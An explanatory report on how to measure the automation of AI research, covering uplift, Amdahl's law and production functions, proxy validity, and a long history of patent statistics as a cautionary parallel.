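# Which indicators can track the automation of AI research

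## What an indicator of automated AI research must measure

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which is the development and improvement of AI systems. They write code, run experiments and sometimes help decide which experiments are worth running. The automation of AI research is the share of this work that has passed from people to AI systems. Nobody can observe that share directly, because research has no natural unit and a handful of companies hold most of the evidence. People therefore track it with proxies, also called indicators, that they can count, such as papers, lines of code or the length of the tasks an AI system can finish. Economists similarly began counting patents decades ago to measure invention.

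### The work, and why people want to track it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research and development (R&D) as a cycle. A researcher chooses an idea, such as a change to training that might improve a model's performance, and designs an experiment to test it. This involves writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Some experiments only need to be started, but a large training run spread over many machines needs someone to watch for failures and step in. The researcher then analyses the results, which suggest ideas for the next cycle.

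Automation has advanced unevenly along this sequence. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on the subject held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It distinguishes research engineers, who mostly write code and keep experiments running, from research scientists, who form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide how to allocate computing power. AI seemed to help most with the engineering. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for proposing ideas or setting a research direction. An indicator based on code therefore covers the part of the work where AI systems made their earliest gains, and may be a poor measure of the rest.

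Companies need information about the automation of AI research to judge whether human reviewers are keeping up with what AI systems produce. Governments need it to decide what companies should report and when stricter rules should begin. The underlying concern is a possible feedback loop, in which better AI systems do better research and so produce still better systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as an extreme planning problem because it could compress decades of progress into years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, urges policymakers to learn more about what happens inside the companies. Outsiders now depend mostly on what the companies choose to release.

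### Capability, share, uplift and acceleration

Writers use "automation" loosely for four different quantities, and a good indicator of one can be a poor indicator of another.

Benchmarks measure capability, meaning what AI systems could do if someone gave them the work. Capability tends to rise before automation does, because a company cannot hand over work that no system can do, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues class benchmark results as leading indicators. But real research has vague goals, messy feedback and projects that depend on one another, so an observer can infer from a rising score that automation is getting closer, but not how close it is. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve.

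Automation in the strict sense is the share of work that AI systems actually do. That share depends mostly on which work is counted and what counts as AI doing it. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. AI systems accounted for over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026 they completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The two figures are compatible because code is only one product of research, and writing it is a less demanding criterion than finishing a piece of work with hardly any supervision.

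AI's share of the work also doesn't show total output. Suppose that a team used to write 100 units of code and that AI now writes 80% of its code. If the team still produces 100 units, people write 20, so AI has taken over most of their coding. If it now produces 500, people still write 100, and AI has raised the team's output fivefold.

Researcher uplift is the number of times faster people would have to work, without AI, to match what they now produce with it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would be worth much less, because they would duplicate one another's efforts, an effect that economists call "stepping on toes". Even for a single worker, uplift can be measured in speed or in value. METR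 (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked about the two separately when it surveyed people about their use of AI, because someone can quickly finish many tasks that were hardly worth doing.

Acceleration is the rate of progress in AI capabilities divided by the rate in some earlier reference period. Progress depends on computing power ("compute"), data and researchers, so it can accelerate for reasons unrelated to automation. It can also fail to accelerate when automation is far advanced.

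### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering shows how far the share of work and the uplift can drift apart. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a job which nobody has sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a fraction p of the original working time becomes s times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did 80% of the work instantly, the remaining 20% would still take as long as before, so output per day would rise at most fivefold. If AI did half the work instantly, output would at most double. If AI did 80% of the work at ten times the speed, output would rise by a factor of about 3.6.

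The ceiling also rises faster as the automated share grows, which makes the share an awkward way to track automation. An increase from 0% to 50% raises the ceiling from one to two, while an increase from 90% to 95% raises it from ten to twenty. Near full automation, a difference of a few percentage points therefore corresponds to a large difference in uplift, yet it could easily fall within the error of a survey or a classification rule.

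Amdahl's law rests on two assumptions. The first is that the fraction p refers to how people spent their time before AI arrived, whereas companies usually report shares of what they produce now. The second is that the list of tasks stays fixed. In practice, people who get a faster tool take on different work. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that users of parallel computers tended to run larger problems instead of the old ones in less time.

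Toner and colleagues present Amdahl's law as one of several models that experts use. In a second model, automation extends to the remaining tasks too, and each gain speeds up the next. In a third, this feedback begins but fizzles out because further discoveries demand more effort than the AI systems add. In a fourth, researchers keep finding new kinds of work that only people can do, so progress may be very fast while people remain central to it. The workshop found that it would be hard to establish in advance which model is right, even with evidence. One expert may see a rising share of automated tasks as the start of an explosion, while another sees it as the quick completion of the easy tasks.

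### Production functions

Economists have a more general tool for the same problem. A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of its inputs. The commonest is the Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies it to a researcher's work, with coding as one input and everything else as the other:

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Y is research output, C the quantity of code, O the quantity of everything else (thinking, planning, writing up), and β the share of working time that coding took before AI. If coding took half the time, β is 0.5, and quadrupling the code while everything else stays the same doubles research output, because the square root of four is two.

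The function has a particular view built into it about how far one input can stand in for another. Inputs are complements when each needs the other. Kwa's example is left and right shoes, where extra left shoes alone are useless. They are substitutes when either will do, like butter and margarine. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), puts this on a scale. At zero the inputs are perfect complements, and large values mean that they are close substitutes. Cobb-Douglas fixes σ at one. A more general form, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function, leaves it open:

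Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If AI makes coding g times faster per hour, and researchers divide their time between coding and other work in the best possible way, Kwa shows that the uplift U is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The fivefold and twofold ceilings therefore apply only when every unit of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. The table shows the formula's results for other cases, assuming that coding originally took half of the researcher's time.

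| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Uplift if coding becomes 10 times faster | Uplift if coding becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 5.5 | no limit |

So the same tenfold gain in coding speed could mean an uplift of less than two or more than five, depending on σ. Converting a figure for coding into a figure for research therefore requires assuming a value of σ, even if the assumption is unstated. Nobody has measured σ well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes a value between zero and one for the tasks that make up AI research, which makes them complements. That seems a sensible default, because a researcher with unlimited code but no ideas would make little progress.

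Inferring acceleration from uplift also requires a production function. Cotra supposes that AI has doubled the rate of progress and works backwards to the uplift that researchers must be getting. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, or three times as fast if they used to supply half of the growth. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. With a Cobb-Douglas function that gives the two equal weight, the uplift must be the square of the acceleration in algorithms, or four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, with considerable uncertainty, because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries faster.

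Kwa estimates that doubling overall research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5, which is lower than Cotra's figure. Kwa's weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, come from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and hardly differ from Cotra's. The estimates differ mostly because Kwa's calculation concerns the speed of research, while Cotra's concerns capabilities, which also depend on growth in training compute. Both assume that labour and compute can substitute for each other to the degree that a Cobb-Douglas function implies. If experiments instead need compute in nearly fixed proportion to ideas, the uplift would have to be much larger, and past some point no uplift would be enough. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the evidence for such a fixed proportion as mixed.

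### What makes a count go up

Most proxies for research are counts, and every count obeys a simple identity:

items recorded = real output × share recorded × items per unit of output

The second factor, the share recorded, is what economists who study patents call propensity, which is the fraction of their inventions that firms choose to patent. The third factor depends on how people divide and write up their work. They can publish one finding as one paper or three, and write the same function in forty lines of code or a hundred.

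Because the factors multiply, small changes in each can produce a large change in the count. If real output doubles, the share recorded rises by half, and people split each unit into twice as many items, the count rises sixfold. The count would also rise sixfold if output stayed the same and the product of the other two factors rose sixfold. The identity holds by definition in both cases, so an observer needs separate evidence on recording habits and the size of the typical item to tell them apart.

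AI makes the difficulty worse than it was for patents, because the tool that may be raising real output can also change the other two factors. Kwa worries that AI systems may write more lines of code than a person would for the same purpose, and that they make it easy to write barely useful code that nobody would have written before. The usual remedy is quality weighting, which counts better items more heavily, but it requires a measure of quality that AI has not also distorted.

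### Testing a proxy

Psychologists call a quantity that cannot be measured directly, such as a personality trait, a construct, and they judge tests of it by their construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of AI benchmarks, defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure, and breaks it into several kinds. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable representation of the phenomenon, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests for the same phenomenon, and discriminant validity if its results do not also track those of tests for something else.

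*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the last two to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and expresses them in the equation x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of readings from the indicators, f the hidden constructs, L a table of how strongly each indicator responds to each construct, and e the error. Lines of code and the number of approved changes may rise together because AI is doing more research, or because both respond to wordier code or to a growing staff. Agreement between two indicators is therefore weak evidence of automation if the same unrelated factors can raise both.

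For a proxy of automated AI research these ideas come down to five questions:

- Does it track the intended quantity? A benchmark score may be a fine measure of capability and a bad one of uplift.
- Is the link stable over time? If 1,000 lines of code meant one thing in 2024 and another in 2026, the trend between those years has no clear meaning.
- What does it leave out? Choosing ideas and judging results leave fewer traces than code does.
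- Can anyone attribute the change to AI? Companies have also been hiring people and buying compute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", and as Cotra describes it, a doubling of the pace counts only if AI is plausibly the cause, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs.
- Does it survive becoming a target?

Two well-known laws support the last of these. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. In the same decade the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. If a company rewards its engineers for approved code, they will produce more of it, but the amount will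 stop tracking research (Goodhart's law). The research itself may also suffer, because engineers spend their time on whatever adds to the count (Campbell's law).

AI companies can have reasons to report either a high figure or a low one. A high figure impresses investors and recruits, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect companies to publish strong benchmark results willingly while perhaps leaving out weak ones. But a high figure can also put a company over a threshold in its own safety policy or, in future, in law, which gives it a reason to prefer a low one. An outsider who knows only the published figure cannot tell which incentive was stronger.

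## Patent counts and the changing propensity to patent

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making or using an invention for a limited time, currently 20 years from the application date in the United States. In return, the inventor must disclose how the invention works. Before granting a patent, an examiner checks that the invention is new, useful and not obvious. Economists have used patent counts to measure invention since at least the 1930s, so they know the faults of this measure far better than anyone yet knows those of merged code or benchmark scores. Much of the problem comes from changes in the propensity to patent, which is the share of inventions that firms patent.

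### Why economists count patents

*Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990), the standard survey of the subject by the Harvard economist Zvi Griliches, explains the appeal of patent data. Patent records are plentiful, cover long periods and show who invented what, and when. Each patent also means that an examiner judged the invention to be new and that the inventor thought it worth the cost of an application.

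Neither test is very demanding. Griliches compares the examiners' standard to that of scientific journals. Inventors filed about 104,000 applications in the United States in 1980, and roughly two in three eventually succeeded. The success rate was over 90% in France until the mid-1970s and about 35% in Germany, so a patent did not mean the same thing in every country.

Jacob Schmookler, who did much of the early work on patent statistics in the 1950s and 1960s, first hoped that they would measure the output of invention. According to Griliches, Schmookler compared total patenting with US productivity growth and found little correlation. He then reinterpreted the count as a measure of inventive activity, meaning the effort people put into inventing. This claim was more modest but still useful, because nobody collected general statistics on R&D spending before the late 1950s.

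### The knowledge production function

If a count is meant to stand for something invisible, it is hard to say how well it does so. Pakes and Griliches (1984), in *Patents and R&D at the Firm Level*, approached the problem by linking the invisible quantity to its visible causes and effects. In its simplest form the model has three equations:

K = R + u

P = aK + v

Z = bK + e

K, which nobody can observe, is the economically valuable knowledge that a firm adds in a given period. R is the firm's research spending, P is its number of patents, and Z is something that new knowledge should affect, such as productivity or the firm's stock market value. The constants a and b convert one unit into another. The first equation is the knowledge production function, in which u stands for luck and for inventive work that the accounts leave out. The term v covers everything other than new knowledge that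 changes the number of patents, including changes in propensity, and e covers the other influences on Z.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

P = aR + au + v

Economists can compare patents with spending but not with knowledge. The scatter in that comparison is au + v, but only v is an error in the patent count. The au term reflects real differences in how much knowledge the research produced. If u, v and e are independent of one another and of spending, the correlation between patents and spending is therefore a lower limit on the correlation between patents and knowledge. But if a firm hires more patent lawyers whenever it hires more researchers, v rises with spending and the observed correlation makes patents look like a better proxy than they are.

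Pakes and Griliches applied the model to 121 large US companies from 1968 to 1975. They related the logarithm of each company's patents to the logarithm of its research spending in the same year and the previous five years. The table gives their results as summarised in *The Value of Patents as Indicators of Inventive Activity* (Griliches, Pakes and Hall, 1986). R² is the share of the variation in patents that research spending accounts for.

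| Comparison | Median R² across seven industry groups | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Between firms, using each firm's eight-year average | 0.87 | 0.77 and 0.97 |
| Within a firm over time | 0.28 | 0.11 and 0.49 |
| Within a firm over time, with time trends removed | 0.16 | 0.06 and 0.47 |

A company that spends much more on research than another in its industry will almost certainly have more patents. The relationship also appears when both quantities are divided by the firm's assets, so company size alone doesn't explain it. But research spending explains little of the rise in a single company's patents from one year to the next.

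There are several possible reasons for the gap. Year-to-year changes in a firm's research spending made up only about 2% of the total variation in spending in the sample. Firms also tend to apply for patents early in a project, whereas most of the money is spent on later development. Finally, firms may patent a larger share of their inventions in some years than in others. Pakes and Griliches could not tell how much of the scatter came from these patenting decisions and how much from luck in the research itself, which a good indicator should pick up. The low R² therefore removes the main evidence that patents are a good measure of change within a firm, though it does not prove that they are a bad one. Following a single AI company's output from quarter to quarter relies on this weaker, within-firm comparison.

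The estimates also showed that, within a firm, a 10% rise in research spending that lasted for several years was associated with a rise of about 6% in patents. At a constant level of spending, patents fell by about 4% a year, except in the drug industry. Either firms were patenting a smaller share of their inventions or each research dollar was producing fewer inventions, and the model could not distinguish between these explanations.

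### The fall in grants in the 1970s

US patent grants peaked around 1970 and declined through most of the decade, with a sharp dip in 1979. Productivity growth slowed in the same period, and some people took the patent figures as a sign that technological opportunities were running out or that the United States had lost its inventive edge.

Griliches tested this by calculating how many patents the office would have granted if its procedures had never changed. He assumed that it always approved 65% of applications and always took the same time over them:

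predicted grants = 0.65 × (0.10 A₁ + 0.61 A₂ + 0.25 A₃ + 0.04 A₄)

Here A₁ is the number of applications filed one year earlier, A₂ the number filed two years earlier, and so on. The predicted series is nearly flat throughout the 1970s because the total number of applications hardly changed. Actual grants followed the number of patent examiners instead. In data going back to 1925, a 10% change in the number of examiners went with a roughly 10% change in grants. Grants dipped in 1979 because the patent office had no budget for printing the patents it had approved. Griliches attributed the apparent technological decline entirely to bureaucratic causes.

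The patent count had measured how many applications patent examiners could process. Merged code also has to pass review, so a company that changes its reviewing staff or approval rules could cause a similarly misleading change in the amount of code it merges.

Counting patents by the year of application removes most of this problem but creates another. Counts for recent years are too low because the patent office has not yet decided on many of the applications. By the end of 1982, it had granted about 97% of the patents that would eventually come from applications made in 1979, but only 75% of those from 1980 and 17% of those from 1981. The raw counts would therefore fall steeply in the last two years of the series even if invention had not declined.

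Part of the decline was real, in that applications by US residents also fell, by about 11% between their peak in 1968–71 and their low point in 1977–83. Griliches (1984), in the introduction to *R&D, Patents, and Productivity*, doubted that this reflected an exhaustion of technology. He thought it more likely that the world economy had weakened and that patents had become less valuable, as lawsuits grew more expensive and competitors learned to search new patents by computer.

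Productivity statistics could not show whether the fall in patent applications reflected a real loss of innovation. Griliches later estimated that if a third of a 10% fall in applications represented such a loss, detecting it with any statistical confidence would take more than seven years of productivity data, even if nothing else affected productivity.

### Fewer patents per research dollar

Patent applications by US residents peaked in the late 1920s, fell, recovered briefly after the war, and then stayed roughly flat until the late 1980s. From 1954 to 1987, companies' research spending grew by about 5% a year after inflation, a fivefold increase. Patents per research dollar therefore fell a long way, and no budget crisis explains this longer trend.

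Griliches interpreted this mainly as a change in what a patent means, which he described as a shrinking yardstick. He argued that a firm applies for a patent when it expects the patent to be worth more than the cost of getting it, including staff time and the harm from disclosure. Rising wages increase that cost, so firms stop applying for patents on their least valuable inventions. The number of patents then falls, and their average value rises.

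How much invention is lost when patenting falls depends on how well inventors can predict an invention's value. If they can predict it well, they give up only the poor inventions, and the total value of invention hardly changes. If they can't predict it at all, valuable inventions fall as much as patenting does. Griliches thought the truth was between these cases but closer to the first.

In many European countries, the owner of a patent has to pay a regular fee to keep it in force, so whether the owner renews it is evidence of its value. Mark Schankerman and Ariel Pakes used renewals to estimate the value of patents in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Patents per scientist fell sharply in all three countries between 1965 and 1975. But the estimated total value of patents per scientist and engineer stayed about the same in Germany and the United Kingdom, and dropped only slightly in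 France.

Other evidence fits the theory less well. Schmookler had suggested that industry was shifting towards fields such as computing where firms patent less, but Griliches calculated that this shift accounted for only about 3%. Edwin Mansfield reported in 1986 that major US corporations had not reduced the fraction of their inventions that they patented. Griliches also considered whether official price indexes understated the rising cost of research. If the real cost of research had risen by 3 or 4 percentage points a year more than the indexes showed, most of the decline in patents per dollar would disappear. But he pointed out that a rise in the cost of research is hard to distinguish from a decline in what research can find.

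The rival explanation is that ideas really are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb argued for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity without using patents, as the growth rate of some outcome, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the effective number of researchers working to improve it. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by their estimate the number of researchers needed for each doubling had grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

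A change in the propensity to patent cannot affect these figures, so they are good evidence that research has become less productive in this sense. They do not show that a patent still represents the same thing it used to. Bloom and colleagues treat a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas, whereas a patent office counts separate inventions, and the percentage improvement from a typical invention may have changed. Both explanations could also be true, since a halving of patents per research dollar could come from fewer inventions per dollar, from fewer patents per invention, or from a fall of about 30% in both. Griliches considered the question of diminishing returns unresolved, although he was fairly optimistic about the answer.

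### The surge after 1984

The trend reversed in the mid-1980s. *Exploring the Patent Explosion* (Hall, 2004) found a statistical break between 1983 and 1984, when the average annual growth of successful US patent applications jumped from 0.3% to 6.9%. Research spending grew by only about 2.4% a year after inflation in the late 1980s, so patents per research dollar rose.

The obvious suspect was a change in the law. In 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court for patent cases, which turned out to be much friendlier to patent owners than the earlier courts. Kortum and Lerner, in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, tested this explanation against others. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which published their working paper, described the tests in a 1998 summary:

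- If the court had made US patents more valuable, inventors from all over the world should have sought more protection in the United States relative to other countries. They did not. The large increase was in patenting by US inventors, both at home and abroad.
- If big companies with established patent departments had benefited most from the reforms, they should account for most of the increase. But small and large firms contributed about equally, and the share of new and infrequent applicants rose.
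- If a breakthrough in one field such as biotechnology or software had caused the surge, the increase should be concentrated there. It was spread across a wide range of technologies.

Kortum and Lerner concluded that firms had become better at managing research, had begun to use information technology in it and had shifted towards applied work that produces more patentable results. On this reading, most of the extra patents represented extra innovation. However, they reached this conclusion by eliminating other explanations and had no direct measure of how well firms managed their research. Their argument would fail if another explanation, which they had not tested in the right form, were correct.

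*The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) proposed an explanation for rising patenting based on a study of the semiconductor industry. In surveys, the industry's managers had consistently rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from research. Yet between 1982 and 1992 the industry's patents per million dollars of research spending doubled, from about 0.3 to 0.6, while the rate barely changed in manufacturing as a whole and fell in pharmaceuticals.

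Hall and Ziedonis interviewed managers at seven semiconductor firms and analysed the patents of 95 firms. The managers described two events that had changed their thinking about patents. In 1986 Polaroid won a lawsuit that forced Kodak out of the instant-camera business and eventually cost it almost $1 billion. At about the same time Texas Instruments successfully enforced its patents on basic chip technology and began charging higher royalties. A chip may use hundreds or thousands of patentable technologies that belong to other companies, and a factory that cost about $100 million in the early 1980s cost over $1 billion by the mid-1990s. An injunction that closed such a factory for even a week could cost millions. Manufacturers therefore built up large patent collections to trade with anyone who might sue them.

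Many of the inventions behind these patents already existed. One manufacturer increased its applications from around 100 in 1993 to over 650 in 1996 while its research budget stayed fairly stable. A manager told the interviewers that the firm had "a lot of patentable inventions sitting around" that it had not previously bothered to patent. Some firms negotiated licences by comparing how many patents each side held, because nobody could work out what the individual patents were worth. This gave them a reason to patent minor inventions that had no other use. It is a clear case of Goodhart's law, since the count became less informative about research once a higher count was worth money.

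The statistical analysis supported the interviews. The increase remained after Hall and Ziedonis accounted for firms entering and leaving the industry, and it came mainly from manufacturers with expensive factories. The timing and the managers' accounts suggested that the legal changes had caused it, even though Kortum and Lerner had found no sign of such an effect in national figures. Their test for an advantage to established patent owners would have missed the firms with most to fear from a lawsuit, which did not necessarily own the most patents already. New companies that only designed chips also patented heavily, but mostly to attract investors and protect niche products.

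Seven interviews in one industry cannot explain a national surge, and the study had to leave out large diversified companies such as IBM because their accounts do not show how much they spend on semiconductor research. Hall's later paper covers more of the economy. When she sorted patents by technology, growth had accelerated in most fields, as Kortum and Lerner had found. When she sorted them by the owner's industry, the acceleration appeared only among firms in electronics, computing and instruments. These firms were patenting more in every technology, including chemistry and mechanical engineering. This looks more like a change of strategy in one group of companies than a general improvement in research, although Hall called for further tests. Better research management may still have contributed, but the doubling in semiconductors is poor evidence for it.

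### What share of inventions firms patent

Anthony Arundel and Isabelle Kabla estimated the propensity to patent in *What Percentage of Innovations Are Patented?* (1998), using a survey of Europe's largest industrial firms. On average, the firms applied for patents on about 36% of their product innovations. The rate ranged from about 8% in textiles to about 79% in pharmaceuticals. For process innovations, such as a better way to manufacture an existing product, the average was about 25%.

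Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh found a similar reluctance in the United States when they surveyed 1,478 industrial research laboratories in 1994 for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). In most industries, the laboratories relied most on secrecy and getting to market first, and least on patents. Common reasons for not applying were that competitors could legally invent around a patent and that the application would reveal too much. Secrecy suits processes especially well, since a firm can sell a product without showing anyone how it was made.

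The surveys also show why industries differ in how they use patents. A drug usually depends on one or a few patents, and a competitor who copies the molecule infringes them. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh call such products discrete. Firms that make complex products, such as telecommunications equipment, need technologies that belong to many other companies, and often use their own patents to force those companies to negotiate. The same number of patents can therefore reflect quite different amounts of invention in the two kinds of industry.

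Patents per research dollar are a poor substitute for such surveys. Drug companies rated patents more effective than companies in any other industry did, but Griliches found that they had far fewer patents per research dollar than paper companies, whose ratings were slightly below average. Good protection encourages firms both to patent more and to spend more on research, so it can raise or lower the ratio of patents to spending.

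A worked example shows how much the propensity matters. Suppose that a firm's patents rise by 60%, from 100 to 160 a year, and that each patent covers one invention. In the first year the firm patented 40% of its inventions, so it made 100 / 0.40 = 250. In the later year it patented 60% of them, so it made 160 / 0.60 = 267. Inventions rose by only about 7%, and most of the increase in patents came from the change in propensity. The result is sensitive to the later share:

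| Share of inventions patented in the later year | Implied number of inventions | Change from 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | +60% |
| 50% | 320 | +28% |
| 60% | 267 | +7% |
| 70% | 229 | −9% |

An error of ten percentage points in the survey could turn a small rise into a large one or into a fall. Errors of that size are plausible, because managers estimate these shares from memory and may disagree about what counts as an invention.

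### Which comparisons survive

Griliches knew about most of these problems and still defended patent data. His main argument was that no other data came close in quantity, accessibility and detail. Often the alternative was no measure at all, and because patents and research spending were strongly related across firms, patents could stand in for spending where nobody had recorded it. He also thought that some of the faults would average out, so large differences in patent counts should still be meaningful even if the value of any single patent is close to random.

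Patent counts are a limited guide to the value of inventions because patents vary so much in value. Estimates from European patent renewals suggest that between 5% and 10% of patents account for half of the total value. Griliches calculated that, with inequality at the upper end of such estimates, the number of patents a typical firm applies for explains only about 7% of the variation in what its new patents are worth. The rest depends on whether they happen to include a rare valuable one. Weighting patents by later citations is an attempt to account for these differences in value.

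Josh Lerner, who had studied the surge with Kortum, later examined errors in patent data with Amit Seru. Their paper *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* found that missing recent patents, combined with changes in who is inventing and where, produce errors that are related to firms' characteristics and so do not cancel out in large samples. A young company in a fast-growing field has a larger share of its output in the recent years that the data cover badly, so it can look less inventive than an older company for reasons unrelated to research. The usual corrections do not always remove this bias.

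Researchers still use patent data despite these problems. *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* (Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho, 2021) examined about 1,800 journal articles that cited Griliches's survey between 1990 and 2019. Many of them used patents to study something other than the total amount of invention, such as where it happens or how much of it concerns green technology. Such studies depend less on the propensity to patent being stable over time, but they still require that it not differ much between the places or fields they compare.

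Patent comparisons are safest between large firms in the same industry and years whose patent counts differ widely. These firms face the same law and patent office and have similar reasons for secrecy. Comparisons between small and large firms are less reliable. Small firms appear to get more patents per research dollar, but the usual samples include only publicly traded companies. One such sample included two-thirds of US manufacturers with at least 1,000 employees but only about 2% of those with 10 to 99. The few small firms that reach the stock market are likely to be unusually inventive. Small firms also do more informal research that never appears in their accounts.

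Comparing patent counts between industries requires an estimate of each industry's propensity to patent, and comparing them between countries requires a common standard of approval, for instance by counting only patents granted by the same office. Small year-to-year changes in a single firm's count mean little. A longer trend can be informative if the law and the firm's strategy have stayed the same, or if there are estimates of the propensity at both ends of the period, though such estimates are rare. Hall and Ziedonis noted that the 1994 survey by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh gave a useful figure for individual firms but, because it covered a single year, could not show how that figure had changed.

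## Weighting patents by citations

Most patents are worth very little and a few are worth a great deal, but a plain count gives them all equal weight. The usual remedy is to weight each patent by the number of later patents that cite it. Modern US patents list earlier patents on the front page to mark the legal limits of the new one. If patent B cites patent A, the owner of B has no claim over what A already covers. Applicants have to disclose the relevant earlier inventions they know of, but the examiner decides which ones appear on the final list.

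### How unequal patents are

Much of the evidence comes from European patent renewal fees, which Mark Schankerman and Ariel Pakes studied. The fee rises as a patent ages, and the patent lapses for good if the owner stops paying. Griliches and colleagues explain how the two economists used renewals to estimate patents' value. A sensible owner pays if the profit expected from the coming year, plus the value of being able to renew again later, exceeds the fee. The share of owners who stop paying at each age therefore shows roughly how many patents are worth less than each fee. Pakes and Schankerman assumed a general shape for the distribution of values and chose the version that best matched the actual dropout rates.

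By their estimates, the average patent right in France and the United Kingdom was worth about $7,000, and one in a hundred was worth more than $70,000. In Germany, where the patent office rejected most applications, the average was about $17,000, and one in a hundred was worth more than $120,000. The method is weakest for the most valuable patents. Their owners renew them until they expire, which shows only that they were worth more than the last fee, so the highest estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

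These estimates are also the basis for the finding by Griliches that a count explains only about 7% of the variation in value. Suppose that a firm's number of patents varies randomly around an average of N (following a Poisson distribution), and that each patent's value is an independent draw with average m and standard deviation s. Then

variance of total value = N × (m² + s²)

If every patent were worth exactly m, the variance would be N × m². The count therefore explains the following share of the variation in total value, where T is s divided by m:

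m² / (m² + s²) = 1 / (1 + T²)

The renewal studies estimate T at between about 2 and 3.6. The 7% assumes a T of 3.6, and a T of 2 gives 20%. A good weight would recover some of the rest.

### CT scanners

Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, tested citation weights on patents for computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce cross-sectional images of the body. The British firm EMI developed the technology in the early 1970s, and about twenty other firms soon followed. The field was small enough for Trajtenberg to find nearly every US patent. He found 501 through a database search and discarded 45 after reading their abstracts.

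He also had a measure of value that owed nothing to patents. For Trajtenberg (1989), *The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations*, he had collected the prices and technical attributes of all the scanners on the US market from 1973 to 1982, along with over 2,000 sales to hospitals. From the hospitals' choices he estimated how much they valued attributes such as speed and resolution. He could then calculate how well off an average buyer was with the scanners on offer in a given year:

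W = (1/k) × ln(e^v₁ + e^v₂ + … + e^vₘ)

Here v₁ to vₘ describe how attractive each of the m scanners was, given its attributes and price, and k is the value of an extra dollar to the buyer, which converts the result into money. The value of a year's innovation is W for that year minus W for the year before, which is what a buyer gains by choosing from that year's scanners instead of the previous year's. Multiplying this by the number of present and expected future buyers gives the total gain. Trajtenberg left out the manufacturers' profits because they added up to about zero.

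His weighted count for a year with n patents is

weighted count = (1 + C₁) + (1 + C₂) + … + (1 + Cₙ)

where C₁ is the number of later CT patents that cite the first patent, and so on. A patent counts as one even if nobody cites it, and each citation adds one more. The table shows some of the results, with money in 1982 dollars.

| Year of application | Patents | Weighted count | Research spending ($ million) | Total gain to buyers ($ million) |
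|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 21 | 199 | 22.6 | 6,926 |
| 1975 | 48 | 242 | 59.7 | 1,503 |
| 1976 | 66 | 235 | 96.1 | 5,959 |
| 1977 | 115 | 260 | 79.7 | 997 |
| 1978 | 71 | 126 | 64.3 | 79 |
| 1979 | 59 | 88 | 56.1 | 73 |

The largest improvements came early, when few firms were in the market. More money and competitors then came in, and patenting rose afterward. The plain count had a correlation of 0.93 with research spending five months earlier, but essentially none with the gains to buyers. The weighted count tracked those gains better. When Trajtenberg included only the scanner manufacturers' patents and allowed three months for an invention to reach the market, its correlation was 0.69 with the gain per buyer and 0.76 with the total gain. Its correlation with research spending was only about 0.6.

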